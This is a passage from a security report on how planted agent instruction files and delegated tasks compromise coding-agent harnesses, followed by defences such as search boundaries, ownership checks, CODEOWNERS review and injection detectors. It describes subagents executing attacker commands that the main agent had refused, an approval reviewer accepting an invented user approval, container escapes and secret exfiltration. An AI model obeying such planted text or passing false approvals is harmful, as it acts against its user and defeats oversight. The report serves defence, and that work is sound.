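That arrangement would be weaker if the second job gave the text to another agent. Hyrax (2026) reports that Pillar Security demonstrated a similar attack on Google's `adk-python` repository in August 2026. The repository had agents with few permissions for outside contributors and more powerful agents for maintainers. Malicious instructions in a pull request could make a weaker agent pass a prompt to a stronger one, which exposed an access token. Separate directories don't prevent this, because the attacker's text travels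 in the message.

### Workers and orchestrators

Many multi-agent tools have an orchestrator that plans the work and workers that carry it out. The workers often run in containers so that an attack on a worker can't easily reach the rest of the system.

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested this separation in 12 open-source tools that use agents to find security weaknesses. In these tools, the orchestrator runs the agent's loop and manages its memory and skills, while the worker runs commands against the computer under test. The researchers assumed an attacker who controls only that computer and wants to take over the machine of the person running the test.

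The attack starts when the tool examines the attacker's computer and the agent runs malicious code in the worker. The attacker then moves from the worker to a more valuable container, usually the orchestrator's. To keep control after someone resets the worker, the attacker changes the tool's source code or related files, which the tool loads the next time it starts. Finally, the attacker breaks out of the containers.

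The researchers reached the operator's machine in 10 of the 12 tools. Three of those 10 had no sandbox, so code that ran in the worker was already on the operator's machine. The attack escaped the sandbox in seven of the nine tools that had one.

As in Novee's finding, a less trusted component writes something that later reaches a more trusted one. But these files contain code, which runs however a model responds to it. The results therefore show how often the separation between components fails, not how often an orchestrator follows a planted instruction file.

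Instruction files could be a second route in some of these tools. PentestGPT uses Claude Code as its harness, Artemis uses Codex, and DarkMoon uses OpenCode. If a worker can write to a directory that one of those harnesses searches, it could leave instructions there instead of code. This follows from the discovery rules and is not one of the study's results.

### Delegated tasks

An agent can also give an attacker's text more authority without writing a file, by delegating a task to a subagent. The harness starts a new conversation and puts the main agent's task description in a user message. If the main agent copied malicious text from a README into that description, the text has the same role as a request from Ana.

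*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. Each agent had to set up and start a simple to-do application from a repository that the attacker controlled. The researchers defined 13 harmful objectives, including stealing a service's key, deleting a database and giving the attacker permanent remote access. They left the malicious code in readable Python so that the models could recognise it.

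In one example, the repository contained a server that would let an outsider run any command on the computer. Codex with GPT-5.5 read the code, recognised the danger and refused to start the server. When the repository's instructions led it to delegate the task to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

The researchers then repeated the attack with automatic permission review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the harness carries them out. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved anything. The main agent had passed on a supposed approval that came from the repository.

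For comparison, the researchers tried three known kinds of prompt injection, with up to ten attempts each. None worked on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, but one achieved seven of the 13 objectives on Gemini CLI. With delegation, the attacker achieved all 13 on every harness, even with automatic review turned on in the three that offer it (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code).

#### What the percentages measure

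Across nine setups, six with full access and three with automatic review, He et al. report average success rates of 97.3% for delegated tasks and 80.3% for a second attack, in which the attacker installs a malicious subagent. Neither figure is the chance that a single attack succeeds from start to finish.

| Result | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 97.3% | How often the attack succeeded once the malicious task had reached a subagent | Attempts in which the task never reached one |
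| 80.3% | How often a malicious subagent caused harm after its installation | Failed attempts to install it |
| 13 of 13 objectives | Whether the attack succeeded at least once | How many attempts it took |

The rates for delegation are lower when every attempt is counted. With full access, Codex carried out the attack in every attempt, but Claude Code did so in only 31.7%. The average over the nine setups is about 65%. These lower rates are a better estimate of the risk from one poisoned repository, though they may matter less to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

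The second attack has two stages, so its overall success rate is also lower than 80.3%. With automatic review, the installation worked on Claude Code in 46.2% of trials. Once installed, the subagent caused harm in 76.5% of attempts. If the two stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time (0.462 × 0.765).

#### How much the role explains

Subagents probably complied partly because the command arrived in the user role, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The main agent had seen the attacker's instructions and often the malicious code, while the subagent received a short command in a new conversation, so it also had less reason to be suspicious. A better test would give the subagent the same command in a message clearly marked as coming from another agent. The reviewer's mistake is stronger evidence, because its stated reason was that the user had approved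 the action.

An installed subagent's definition, the file that describes its job, reaches the model at the system level, but attacks placed there did not always succeed. When the researchers described the harmful behaviour openly in the definition, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and setup, and in none on Claude Code. The 80.3% figure is for a version in which the definition only referred to a separate script and discouraged the subagent from inspecting it.

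The same problem affects scheduled tasks and persistent goals, which a harness stores and later sends back to the model as user messages. He et al. tested four such features in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and the attacks achieved all 13 objectives with each. These attacks are harder to trace because the command may run long after the agent read the malicious text.

### What a subagent inherits

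A subagent starts with a new conversation, so it won't know that the main agent has identified a README as malicious unless the main agent mentions this in the delegated task.

If the harness repeats the search it ran at launch for the subagent, both agents receive the same instruction files, including any planted ones. The planted files could then also influence a subagent that Ana uses to check the main agent's work. If the harness skips the search, the subagent avoids the planted files but also misses the team's own rules.

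Ana can test this by adding a made-up code word to her CLAUDE.md. She then asks the main agent to have a subagent report the code word without opening any files or getting the word from the main agent. If the subagent reports the correct word, the file was probably in its context. She should repeat the test for each type of subagent she uses, since they may differ.

#### Definition files

A subagent's definition can also be a planted file. Claude Code keeps custom definitions in `.claude/agents/` directories and finds a project's definitions by searching upward from the working directory. If that search continues past the project root, as it does for CLAUDE.md, someone who can write to `/work` could supply subagents to every project below it.

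A planted definition affects only the subagent that uses it, whereas a planted CLAUDE.md reaches the main agent directly. But within that subagent, the definition has a higher role than the delegated task. He et al. point out that in Codex, a custom subagent takes precedence over a built-in one of the same name. This is another form of shadowing, since the main agent asks for the usual subagent and gets the attacker's version, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it to choose an unfamiliar one.

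In the experiments, the attacker installed the malicious subagent's definition together with a changed instruction file that directed ordinary requests to the subagent. The user later asked the main agent only to start the to-do server. The main agent passed this request to the subagent, which added malicious code to the server before starting it.

#### Permissions

A subagent normally runs under the same account as the main agent, so any difference in their permissions has to come from the harness. In the tests by He and colleagues, the permission mode also applied to subagents. They ran commands without review in full-access mode, and the reviewer checked their actions in automatic-review mode. A user who turns off approval prompts for the main agent should expect its subagents to run without them too.

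Ana may also restrict a subagent in its definition file, for example by giving it tools for reading but not for editing. Another agent that can edit that file can remove the restriction before the subagent next starts.

### When the main agent opens a subagent's files

Subagents that work in parallel often need their own copies of a project so that they don't overwrite each other's changes. Git offers worktrees for this, which are extra working copies of the same repository in other directories. Each worktree contains the project's instruction files.

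Suppose Ana starts Claude Code in `shop` and a subagent works in a worktree inside it:

```
/home/ana/work/shop/
├── CLAUDE.md
├── services/
└── worktrees/
    └── search-fix/
        ├── CLAUDE.md
        └── services/
```

Claude Code's documented rule for on-demand loading then leads to the following result:

1. The subagent reads a malicious issue while fixing the search function and adds a line to the CLAUDE.md in `search-fix`.
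2. It finishes the task and reports back. The main agent normally receives this report as tool output.
3. The main agent opens a changed file in `search-fix` to check the work.
4. Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md from `search-fix` and gives the main agent the added line in the user role.

This derivation is untested, and Claude Code may treat worktrees differently from ordinary subdirectories. If it is correct, checking the subagent's work would expose the main agent to the planted line, which would have more authority than the subagent's own report. Most of the file would be identical to the CLAUDE.md in `shop`, so Ana could easily mistake it for a harmless duplicate.

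The location of the subagent's files matters a lot. The table assumes that Ana started the main agent in `shop` and that the agent stays there. Its entries follow from the documented rules but have not been tested.

| Where the subagent changes an instruction file | Main agent is Claude Code | Main agent is Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A worktree inside `shop` | Loads when the main agent opens a file near it | Does not load |
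| A worktree beside `shop`, such as `/home/ana/work/search-fix` | Does not load | Does not load |
| The top of `shop` itself | Loads after the harness summarises a long conversation, or in the next session | Loads in the next session |

Placing worktrees outside the project avoids on-demand loading, but the subagent's edit can still reach the project through Git. If the subagent commits its edit to CLAUDE.md and the main agent merges the branch, the merge adds the planted line to the project's main instruction file. Every later session in `shop` then loads the line, as do the sessions of colleagues who download the commit. Ana can check for this before a merge by listing the instruction files that the branch changes.

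### From one project to all of them

A planted file in `shop` normally affects only people and agents who work there. To reach all of Ana's projects, an agent has to change one of her personal files, such as `~/.codex/AGENTS.md`. In the Gemini CLI demonstration described earlier, the model did this with a built-in memory tool that the sandbox didn't restrict.

In its normal mode, Codex asks for approval before it changes files outside the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An agent that Ana starts in `shop` therefore can't rewrite her personal file with its editing tool without asking her.

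The protection depends on what counts as the workspace. If Ana starts Codex in her home directory, the workspace includes most of her files. Her personal CLAUDE.md for Claude Code is in `/home/ana/.claude/`, so Codex could change it without asking unless the sandbox protects that directory separately.

OpenAI says the workspace also includes temporary directories such as `/tmp` by default. A Codex agent that can otherwise write only to `shop` could therefore plant a CLAUDE.md in `/tmp` for Claude Code, even though Codex doesn't read files of that name by default. Using different instruction files doesn't stop one product's agent from planting instructions for another's if it can write to the other's search path. This too is inferred from the two vendors' rules.

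Installing a subagent can have a similarly wide effect. In the attack by He and colleagues, the harness loaded the malicious subagent and the changed instruction file every time it restarted, so both could outlast the repository they came from.

#### A planted file in a Downloads folder

A file's origin can be hard to trace, as a recent case shows. On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a planted AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the file contained instructions for a coding agent to install `function-color`, a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran. In the company's tests, similar files took control of Codex and Claude Code.

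The company could not determine how the file reached the folder, so there is no evidence that another agent wrote it. But any program with limited access could easily leave such a file in a Downloads folder. Browsers save files there all the time, and few people check the folder before asking an agent to sort it.

Claude Code is probably more exposed than Codex to an instruction file that a less privileged agent leaves in Downloads. Claude Code searches upward through parent folders, so it could also reach the file when it runs in a folder unpacked from an archive inside Downloads, unless it finds one of its own instruction files on the way up.

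## What a user approves by trusting a folder

When Ana first opens a project, her harness may ask whether she trusts the folder, and it saves her answer. This answer, called folder trust, determines whether the harness uses settings and programs that come with the project. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, the code editor VS Code has a similar feature that lets the user decide whether the editor and its extensions may run a project's code without explicit approval.

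If accepting this prompt means agreeing to everything the agent then loads, a planted file in a trusted folder isn't a security flaw. Whether Ana agreed to all of that depends on the question the harness showed her and what her answer covers.

### What each agent records

Claude Code shows its trust dialog when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted. Inside a Git repository, the answer applies from the repository's root down. If Ana starts in `shop/api` and `shop` is the root, she approves all of `shop` except any other Git repository inside it. Outside a repository, her answer covers the starting directory and its subdirectories, with the same exception. Claude Code saves her answer unless she starts in her home directory, where it lasts only for that session.

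When a user trusts a folder, she activates settings that give the agent more freedom. These include allow rules, which let it run certain commands without asking, and extra directories it may use. The trust dialog lists both. Rules that restrict the agent apply even if she doesn't trust the folder.

The dialog doesn't determine which CLAUDE.md files load. In its guide to these files, Anthropic mentions separate approval only for imports and linked rule files from outside the working directory.

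Codex ignores an untrusted project's `.codex/` directory, including its settings, hooks and command rules. OpenAI doesn't list AGENTS.md among the ignored files, so it probably loads whether or not the user trusts the project. Even in a trusted project, Codex ignores some settings, such as those that would redirect the user's credentials.

In Gemini CLI, folder trust is off by default, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Users who turn it on can trust the folder, trust its parent folder or decline. If they decline, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and prompts them before using any tool. Barbaste and colleagues report that Gemini CLI combines GEMINI.md files only in trusted folders.

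| Agent | What one approval covers | How long it lasts | When instruction files load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The Git repository, or the starting directory if there is none | Saved, except in the home directory | At launch, including files from above the approved folder |
| Codex | The project's settings, hooks and rules | Saved, but a changed hook needs a new review | Probably regardless of the answer |
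| Gemini CLI, with folder trust on | The folder, or its parent and everything below it | Saved until the user changes it | After approval |

If Ana has connected Gemini CLI to her code editor, the editor's trust setting for a folder overrides the one saved in Gemini CLI. A folder she trusted months ago to get an editor extension working may therefore count as trusted for the agent too.

### Does approval make the files her own instructions?

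Ana's trust in `shop` arguably covers instructions she hasn't read. She can't read every file in a large project, and by trusting the folder she accepts guidance from the people who maintain it. If they change the test command next week, she probably wants her agent to use the new one without asking her.

But Anthropic doesn't treat a project's files as the user's own, even after approval. Claude Code prompts Ana about external imports in a project's files, but normally not about those in her personal CLAUDE.md, because Anthropic assumes that she wrote that file. Anthropic doesn't rely on that assumption in Cowork, a feature of its desktop app, where Claude Code skips any import in the personal file that leads outside the working directory.

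So Ana's approval means, at most, that she accepts guidance from the people who maintain the folder. Several kinds of file don't contain guidance from those people.

#### Files above the approved folder

Suppose Ana starts Claude Code in `/work/shop/api` on the shared server and accepts the trust dialog. She has approved only `/work/shop`, but Claude Code also loads the CLAUDE.md in `/work`, which every user of the server can edit.

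An approval can also cover too much. If Ana tells Gemini CLI to trust the parent folder of her projects, her approval covers every project she ever downloads there. Claude Code has a milder version of this problem outside repositories. If she trusts her Downloads folder, her approval covers archives she unpacks there later, but not repositories she clones there. She must still approve an unpacked archive's exact folder before its allow rules take effect.

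#### Files that arrive later

Folder trust applies to a location and remains in effect when the files there change. Ana may approve `shop` on Monday, when its CLAUDE.md has ten harmless lines. On Tuesday, she may check out a stranger's pull request that adds an eleventh line. The repository root is the same, so under the documented rule Claude Code doesn't ask again.

Attackers have exploited projects that developers had already opened. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

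Codex has a partial solution for hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has stored a hash of each hook definition the user has reviewed. If the definition no longer matches its hash, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. The hash doesn't cover any script that the hook runs, so someone can still change the script without triggering another review.

The same method would work better for an AGENTS.md without imports, because the file contains the whole instruction. But it would interrupt Ana after every legitimate edit. If her team changes the file twice a week, she would get about 100 prompts a year for one project.

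#### Other people's code inside the folder

When a user trusts a repository, Claude Code doesn't extend that trust to its submodules, because each submodule is a repository of its own. Vendored code and installed packages usually aren't separate repositories, so the trust covers them.

A submodule's instructions may still load despite the exclusion. If Ana starts in `shop` and the agent opens a file in the submodule, the rule for on-demand loading applies, and Anthropic's guide mentions no trust check at that point. This follows from the documentation but has not been tested.

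#### Files the user never saw

Before Gemini CLI asks the user to trust a folder, it scans the folder and lists the commands, tool servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds. It also warns about dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. The list doesn't include GEMINI.md, so Ana could read the whole dialog and still not know that the folder contains that file.

A repository's CLAUDE.md can include an instruction to run a certain command, but it can't change which commands Claude Code permits. The instruction becomes more dangerous if the repository also includes an allow rule for that command, because the agent may then run it without asking once the user accepts the trust dialog. The dialog shows the user the allow rule but not the instruction.

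### TrustFall

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) tested what happens immediately after a user trusts a folder. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky prepared a repository that defined its own tool server and opened it in four command-line agents. All four started the server as soon as the user trusted the folder. Each prompt defaulted to yes, so pressing Enter once was enough. In Claude Code, which *TrustFall* examines in most detail, the server ran outside any sandbox with the user's full permissions.

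| Agent | Did the dialog mention tool servers? | Did it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.129 | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Older versions of Claude Code warned that a project's server settings could run code, and let users trust the folder while keeping its servers turned off. Version 2.1 replaced this warning with a general question about whether the user had created the project or trusted it.

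Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI, the company treats the trust dialog as the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who accepts it has consented to everything in that configuration. Anthropic had earlier fixed a flaw that let servers start before the user answered, because that did cross the boundary. Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic places the boundary, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog doesn't mention. Adversa AI concluded that the behaviour was a shared convention and not one vendor's mistake, but its report includes no response from the makers of the other three agents.

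Anthropic's position works as a rule for deciding which reports count as vulnerabilities, but it is less accurate about what users agreed to. Claude Code had a separate red warning, with "No, exit" as the default, for a different project setting that turns off permission prompts. Anthropic evidently didn't think the general question about trusting the folder was enough for that setting.

The dialog has also changed since Adversa AI's report. It now lists allow rules and extra directories, and Anthropic says a project's tool servers have their own approval prompt, though the prompt doesn't appear in some sessions. Part of the report's criticism may therefore be out of date.

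Even if Anthropic is right about a project's configuration, its argument doesn't cover a CLAUDE.md in `/work`, because that file isn't part of the project. A user who accepts a dialog about `shop` hasn't consented to that file.

Trusting a folder can also expose the user to an untrusted search path in the original sense. Datadog Security Labs found that a trusted project's settings could change where Claude Code looked for Git, so that it ran a program from the repository instead, before the user had typed a prompt. Datadog recommends treating the decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script.

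### What users understand

Adversa AI compared the wording of the dialogs but didn't test how people read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see and review, such as changed files and logs. Activity behind the scenes is less clear to them, and agents load instruction files automatically, behind the scenes.

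The study covers permission requests in general, but its warning that repeated approval can reflect fatigue instead of preference probably applies to folder trust too. A developer who opens several new repositories a day may accept each dialog out of habit.

### A repository that borrowed another folder's trust

A flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-40068, shows another problem with tying trust to a path. According to the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious repository could make versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 treat it as part of a folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog and run the hooks in the repository's settings. The attack worked only if the user downloaded the repository and started Claude Code in it, and the attacker knew or guessed a trusted path. Version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

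A developer who has trusted `shop` shouldn't have to approve each of its worktrees, so Claude Code works out which main repository a worktree belongs to. The vulnerable versions relied on a Git file for this without validating its contents, which an attacker could have written.

A harness therefore can't safely let an unapproved folder determine which approval applies to it. Codex follows the same principle by ignoring a project's own settings when it looks for the project root.

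After the fix, the saved record still identifies a location, not an author. If Ana deletes a trusted repository and later clones a different one to the same path, the old approval should still apply under Anthropic's documented rule.

### The separate approval for imports

Unlike the trust dialog, Claude Code's dialog for external imports lists the files whose text would reach the model as instructions. If a project's CLAUDE.md imports `/work/shared/style.md`, Ana sees that path before the text loads.

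The dialog appears only once per project, whatever Ana answers. If she accepts, a later commit could apparently import another outside file without a new prompt, because she has already approved external imports for the project. The dialog lists the files that will load but doesn't show their contents, which can change afterwards.

The prompt is useful mainly because it shows that a harness can name an instruction file and wait for approval before loading it. Claude Code could do the same for a CLAUDE.md in a parent directory.

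### Runs with no person present

A run started with `claude -p`, or through Anthropic's kit for building the agent into other software, never shows the trust dialog. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that the `-p` option disabled trust verification. Its later documentation says that Claude Code skips a project's allow rules in such a run unless someone has already trusted that exact folder. But according to the same documentation, Claude Code treats the run as trusted when deciding whether it may run Git to check where a settings file came from.

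Adversa AI used its own repository to test an automated run on GitHub. The official component for running Claude Code there enabled the project's tool servers automatically, without anyone accepting the trust dialog. Seconds after the workflow started, the test server had sent the machine's environment variables, including a secret planted for the test, to an outside address.

Gemini CLI is stricter when folder trust is on, and stops an automated run with an error if the folder is untrusted. The operator can override this with an option or an environment variable, which trusts the folder for that session. But a team that puts the override in a workflow decides once to trust the folder for every pull request the workflow processes.

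Other software can also approve a folder on the user's behalf. *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026) describes a program that creates Claude Code's approval records for a new folder before starting Claude Code there, so that no dialog blocks the terminal. Those records are not evidence that a person looked at the folder.

### What an informed prompt would show

For Ana's consent to be informed, the prompt would have to identify the instruction files and the people who can change them. It would also have to tell her what the agent could do if it followed them. For the shared server, it might look like this:

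```
Start the agent in /work/shop/api?

Instruction files that will load now:
  /work/CLAUDE.md        outside this repository
                         every user of this server can edit it
  /work/shop/CLAUDE.md   from the shop's repository
                         3 lines changed since your last approval

More files may load later, including 2 under vendor/.

The agent can read your private keys and publish the shop's code.

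> Start without instruction files
  Show the text
  Accept these versions
```

A harness could collect most of this information already. The operating system records who can write to `/work`, and Git records what changed in `shop`. Finding out who wrote vendored files is harder, because Git may show only the colleague who copied them in. The default option would let Ana work on the project without accepting its instructions, much as the older Claude Code dialog let users trust a folder without its servers.

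The trust prompt can't show the text of files that don't exist yet. If a new CLAUDE.md appears under `vendor` during the session, the harness would have to ask the user again before loading it, or give it to the model as ordinary tool output.

More prompts don't guarantee better decisions, however. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped its task, a person had explicitly approved the action. Detailed prompts are therefore best kept for unusual events, such as the first appearance of a file that someone outside the project can edit. Ana's own team could then change its test command without interrupting her.

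## Technical defences and what each one stops

A prompt helps only if Ana reads it and judges the file correctly. Other defences work without her attention by restricting where the harness searches, who can write there, how the text reaches the model, or what the agent can do afterward. Most cover only one or two of the three ways to plant a file: in a shared parent directory, in a dependency or pull request, and through a less privileged agent.

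### Limiting the search

#### Stopping at a boundary

Codex stops its upward search at the project root. In April 2026, Claw Code's developers proposed the same for their agent, a change they estimated at 30 to 50 lines of code. The search would stop at the top of the Git repository or at the nearest directory with Claw Code's own settings (`.claw.json` or `.claw/`), or at the user's home directory if it found neither. They also wanted the searches for skills and subagents to use the same boundary, so that nobody could fix one search and forget the others.

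With this limit, a session in `shop` no longer loads `/work/CLAUDE.md`. The home directory limit doesn't protect a project in `/tmp`, and Max could create `/tmp/.claw/` to make `/tmp` the project root, just as he could plant a `.git` for Codex. The stricter version released in June closes the first gap but probably not the second, because he can still plant a `.git`.

A boundary also blocks useful parent files, such as the one with Ana's rules for commit messages. Everything inside the project still loads, including files from dependencies and less privileged agents.

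#### Checking who owns a file

Crush, an open-source coding agent from Charm, has search functions that check ownership. In *feat(fsext): stop upward lookup at a boundary directory*, Rocha added versions that also stop at a directory the caller chooses. If the caller forgets to choose one, they search only the starting directory, so the mistake narrows the search. The change doesn't alter Crush's existing searches, so it isn't evidence that Crush protects its instruction files this way.

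The functions accept a file only if it has the same owner as the starting directory. Max's `/tmp/CLAUDE.md` fails this check when Ana starts in her own `/tmp/demo`. One of the functions also ignores a match in the home directory itself, so it would skip a forgotten `/home/ana/CLAUDE.md`.

An ownership check can accept untrusted files and reject legitimate ones. Files created by a library or another agent under Ana's account still pass because Ana owns them. If several colleagues share one copy of `shop`, the check may reject the team's own AGENTS.md because a colleague created it. If Ana lets the `devs` group edit a file in `/work`, a colleague can change the text while she remains its owner. A harness should also check who can write to the file and its directory. It should examine symbolic links as well as their targets, since Max could otherwise link to a file that Ana owns but a stranger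 wrote.

#### Excluding known paths

Claude Code lets users exclude instruction files by path. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code in a monorepo or large codebase* recommends this for directories the user never works in, including vendored code. On the shared server, Ana could put the following in her personal settings:

```json
{
  "claudeMdExcludes": [
    "/work/CLAUDE*.md",
    "/work/.claude/**",
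    "**/vendor/**",
    "**/node_modules/**"
  ]
}
```

The first two patterns cover the shared parent directory, and the others cover dependencies. Claude Code reads a project's settings only from the directory where the session starts, so a list in `shop/.claude/settings.json` has no effect when she starts in `shop/api`. A list in her personal settings applies whether she starts in `shop` or `shop/api`.

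The list also has to name the right directories in advance. If a colleague copies a library into `third_party`, which isn't on the list, the library's instruction file loads. And Ana has to remove the exclusion for `vendor` if she later works on a library there and needs its guidance.

She can also block the agent from opening the directory with a deny rule such as `Read(./vendor/**)`. The rule should usually prevent on-demand loading too, because that starts when the agent opens a nearby file. But Anthropic says the rule covers only Claude Code's own file tools and recognised commands such as `cat` and `grep` when they name the path. A script can still open the files, and a project-wide search can still print their text. The rule also keeps the agent from reading library code when it needs to find a bug there.

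### Protecting the files

#### Making them read-only to agents

The most direct defence against a less privileged agent is to stop it from writing instruction files. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists this among its mandatory controls. The ban covers settings, hooks and skills as well as files such as CLAUDE.md, even inside the workspace. The agent can't ask for an exception, so a person has to make every change by hand.

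Ordinary file permissions don't stop an agent from changing or adding instruction files. If Ana removes write permission from `AGENTS.md`, an agent running under her account can restore the permission, or delete the file and create another. It can also create an `AGENTS.override.md`. The sandbox therefore has to stop the agent from creating or changing files with certain names in any directory. One workaround is to put an empty, read-only file under each name, but an empty `AGENTS.override.md` might hide the `AGENTS.md` next to it.

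NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the block, because a harness can inspect a tool request before running it but can't control what a script does after it starts. The same block should apply to the container where Ana's team runs its tests. Otherwise a malicious library can write an AGENTS.md there, as in the demonstration with the Go program.

Few harnesses come close to this. Li and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 harnesses they studied let the agent change its own configuration files when the user had turned off approval prompts. Only Claude Code and Aider still prompted for approval. These files hold settings rather than instructions, but in Codex and Gemini CLI the settings can add instructions to the context or name more places to load instructions from.

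The block makes the sandbox somewhat less convenient to use. The `/init` command no longer works there, and the agent can't add a rule to CLAUDE.md when asked or use Git to switch to a branch with different instruction files. The block also doesn't apply to Max, or to files that Ana downloads outside the sandbox.

#### Requiring review

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, who work on threat research at Google, recommend in *Beyond source code* (2026) that organisations define which files for agents a repository may contain and review them automatically before merging. They describe a skill containing instructions to steal passwords and keys under the pretext of maintenance and to hide this from the user. No antivirus scanner detected it in almost two months of circulation. Scanners mostly look for known malicious code, and the skill was written in ordinary English.

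Anthropic's guide also recommends reviewing changes to CLAUDE.md, but "like any other documentation change", mainly so that the instructions keep up with the code. That is too lenient for text that an agent may carry out with Ana's permissions. On GitHub, a team can require approval from particular people with a file called CODEOWNERS:

```
AGENTS*.md    @shop/maintainers
CLAUDE*.md    @shop/maintainers
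.claude/      @shop/maintainers
```

These patterns apply in every directory, including `vendor`, if the repository's rules require approval from code owners. Reviewers should read the raw file to see any HTML comments as well. Claude Code removes most of these comments from a CLAUDE.md before the model sees it, so that maintainers can leave notes for each other. But according to Anthropic, it keeps comments inside code blocks, and the model sees every comment if it opens the file with its reading tool.

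Review takes maintainers' time and covers only what appears in Git, so it misses installed packages and any AGENTS.md that another agent has written but not committed.

#### Using the main branch's instructions

When an agent reviews a pull request, review by people comes too late. The workflow can instead take the instruction files from the protected main branch. After checking out the contributor's version, it could run this command before starting Codex:

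```
git restore --source=origin/main -- ':(glob)**/AGENTS*.md'
```

This restores the main branch's version of every matching file and deletes any that exist only in the pull request. It would have removed the `AGENTS.override.md` in the demonstration by Li and colleagues. The agent can still see the contributor's changes to instruction files in the diff, as text to review.

A contributor who improves the team's AGENTS.md can't see the effect until someone merges the change. The command also has to list every filename the harness accepts. It does nothing about files outside the repository or files the team has already merged.

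### Changing how the text reaches the model

#### Showing where each file came from

A harness can show the path and source of every file it loads. In Claude Code, the `/memory` command lists the loaded files and opens any of them in an editor. Claw Code's April proposal would have reported each file's path and size in a machine-readable form. A program that starts many agents could then refuse to start one if the list included an unexpected file from a directory above the project.

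The list takes almost no effort to produce and works for all three planting cases. But it protects Ana only if she or a program acts on it, and the text may already be in the model's context by the time she sees it.

#### Giving nested files a lower role

Gemini CLI normally puts a project's instruction files in the system role, but uses the user role when it loads them on demand. A harness could give nested files even less authority by delivering them as tool output, as it would a README. In a monorepo, though, this would also reduce the weight of legitimate nested files, such as a payments team's own AGENTS.md.

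Delegation can move text from a lower role back to a higher one. In one attack by He and colleagues, a README contained a request for the main agent to act as a coordinator and leave the commands to subagents.

Labels have a similar weakness. Almost all the harnesses that Li and colleagues studied use plain-text tags to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. A planted file can contain a copy of the closing tag, so whatever follows it seems to come from outside the file. A harness that labels `vendor/lib/CLAUDE.md` as untrusted must therefore remove or alter such tags in the file.

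#### Scanning for injections

Hermes Agent scans for typical attack phrases, while other tools use a small model trained to recognise prompt injection. Liu (2026) tested 15 of these detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. On ordinary READMEs, emails and web pages, one flagged 0.1% of harmless passages and another flagged 99.9%. Liu excluded two other detectors because they flagged every harmless README passage.

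The study also measured how many attacks each detector caught with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the output of simulated tools, while BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Detector | Harmless ordinary text flagged at default setting | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
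|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A detector's good score on one kind of text is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Liu attributes this to training, since PIGuard was trained on many complete BIPIA texts and Horizon-Labs on text in the form that agents receive. None of the three benchmarks consists of instruction files, which are probably harder to classify because a harmless AGENTS.md is also full of commands. For example, "Do not edit `dist/` by hand" is an instruction to an agent, just like an injection.

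If each of the 88 AGENTS.md files in OpenAI's main repository had five passages of the length Liu tested, even Horizon-Labs' low false-alarm rate of 1.1% would produce about five false alarms (440 × 0.011), and each could remove a team's legitimate rules.

The detection rates are also upper limits, because the attacks were fixed in advance. A real attacker can try different wordings until one goes undetected, much as Wang and colleagues did. Some planted files also contain nothing suspicious. For example, an `AGENTS.override.md` with a single formatting rule still removes the team's security rules from the context.

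### Enforcing limits outside the model

The remaining defences assume that a planted file has reached the model and try to limit what the agent can do. Asking the model to be careful is the cheapest approach, but it works poorly. *CARI* (2026) tested two kinds of warning against malicious text in tool output and error messages:

| Warning in the prompt | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
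|---|---|---|---|
| General warning about misleading text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning about misleading text | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The detailed list stopped most attacks, but with it GPT-5.4-mini completed only about a fifth of the harmless tasks. Both models are well behind current models, which may handle such a list better.

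#### Written rules and built-in controls

Claude Code often has no built-in control that could replace a security rule written in CLAUDE.md. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) used a language model to pick out 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compare them with Claude Code's documented controls. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. By the strictest standard, 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule without extra code. Looser standards raised this to about 16%.

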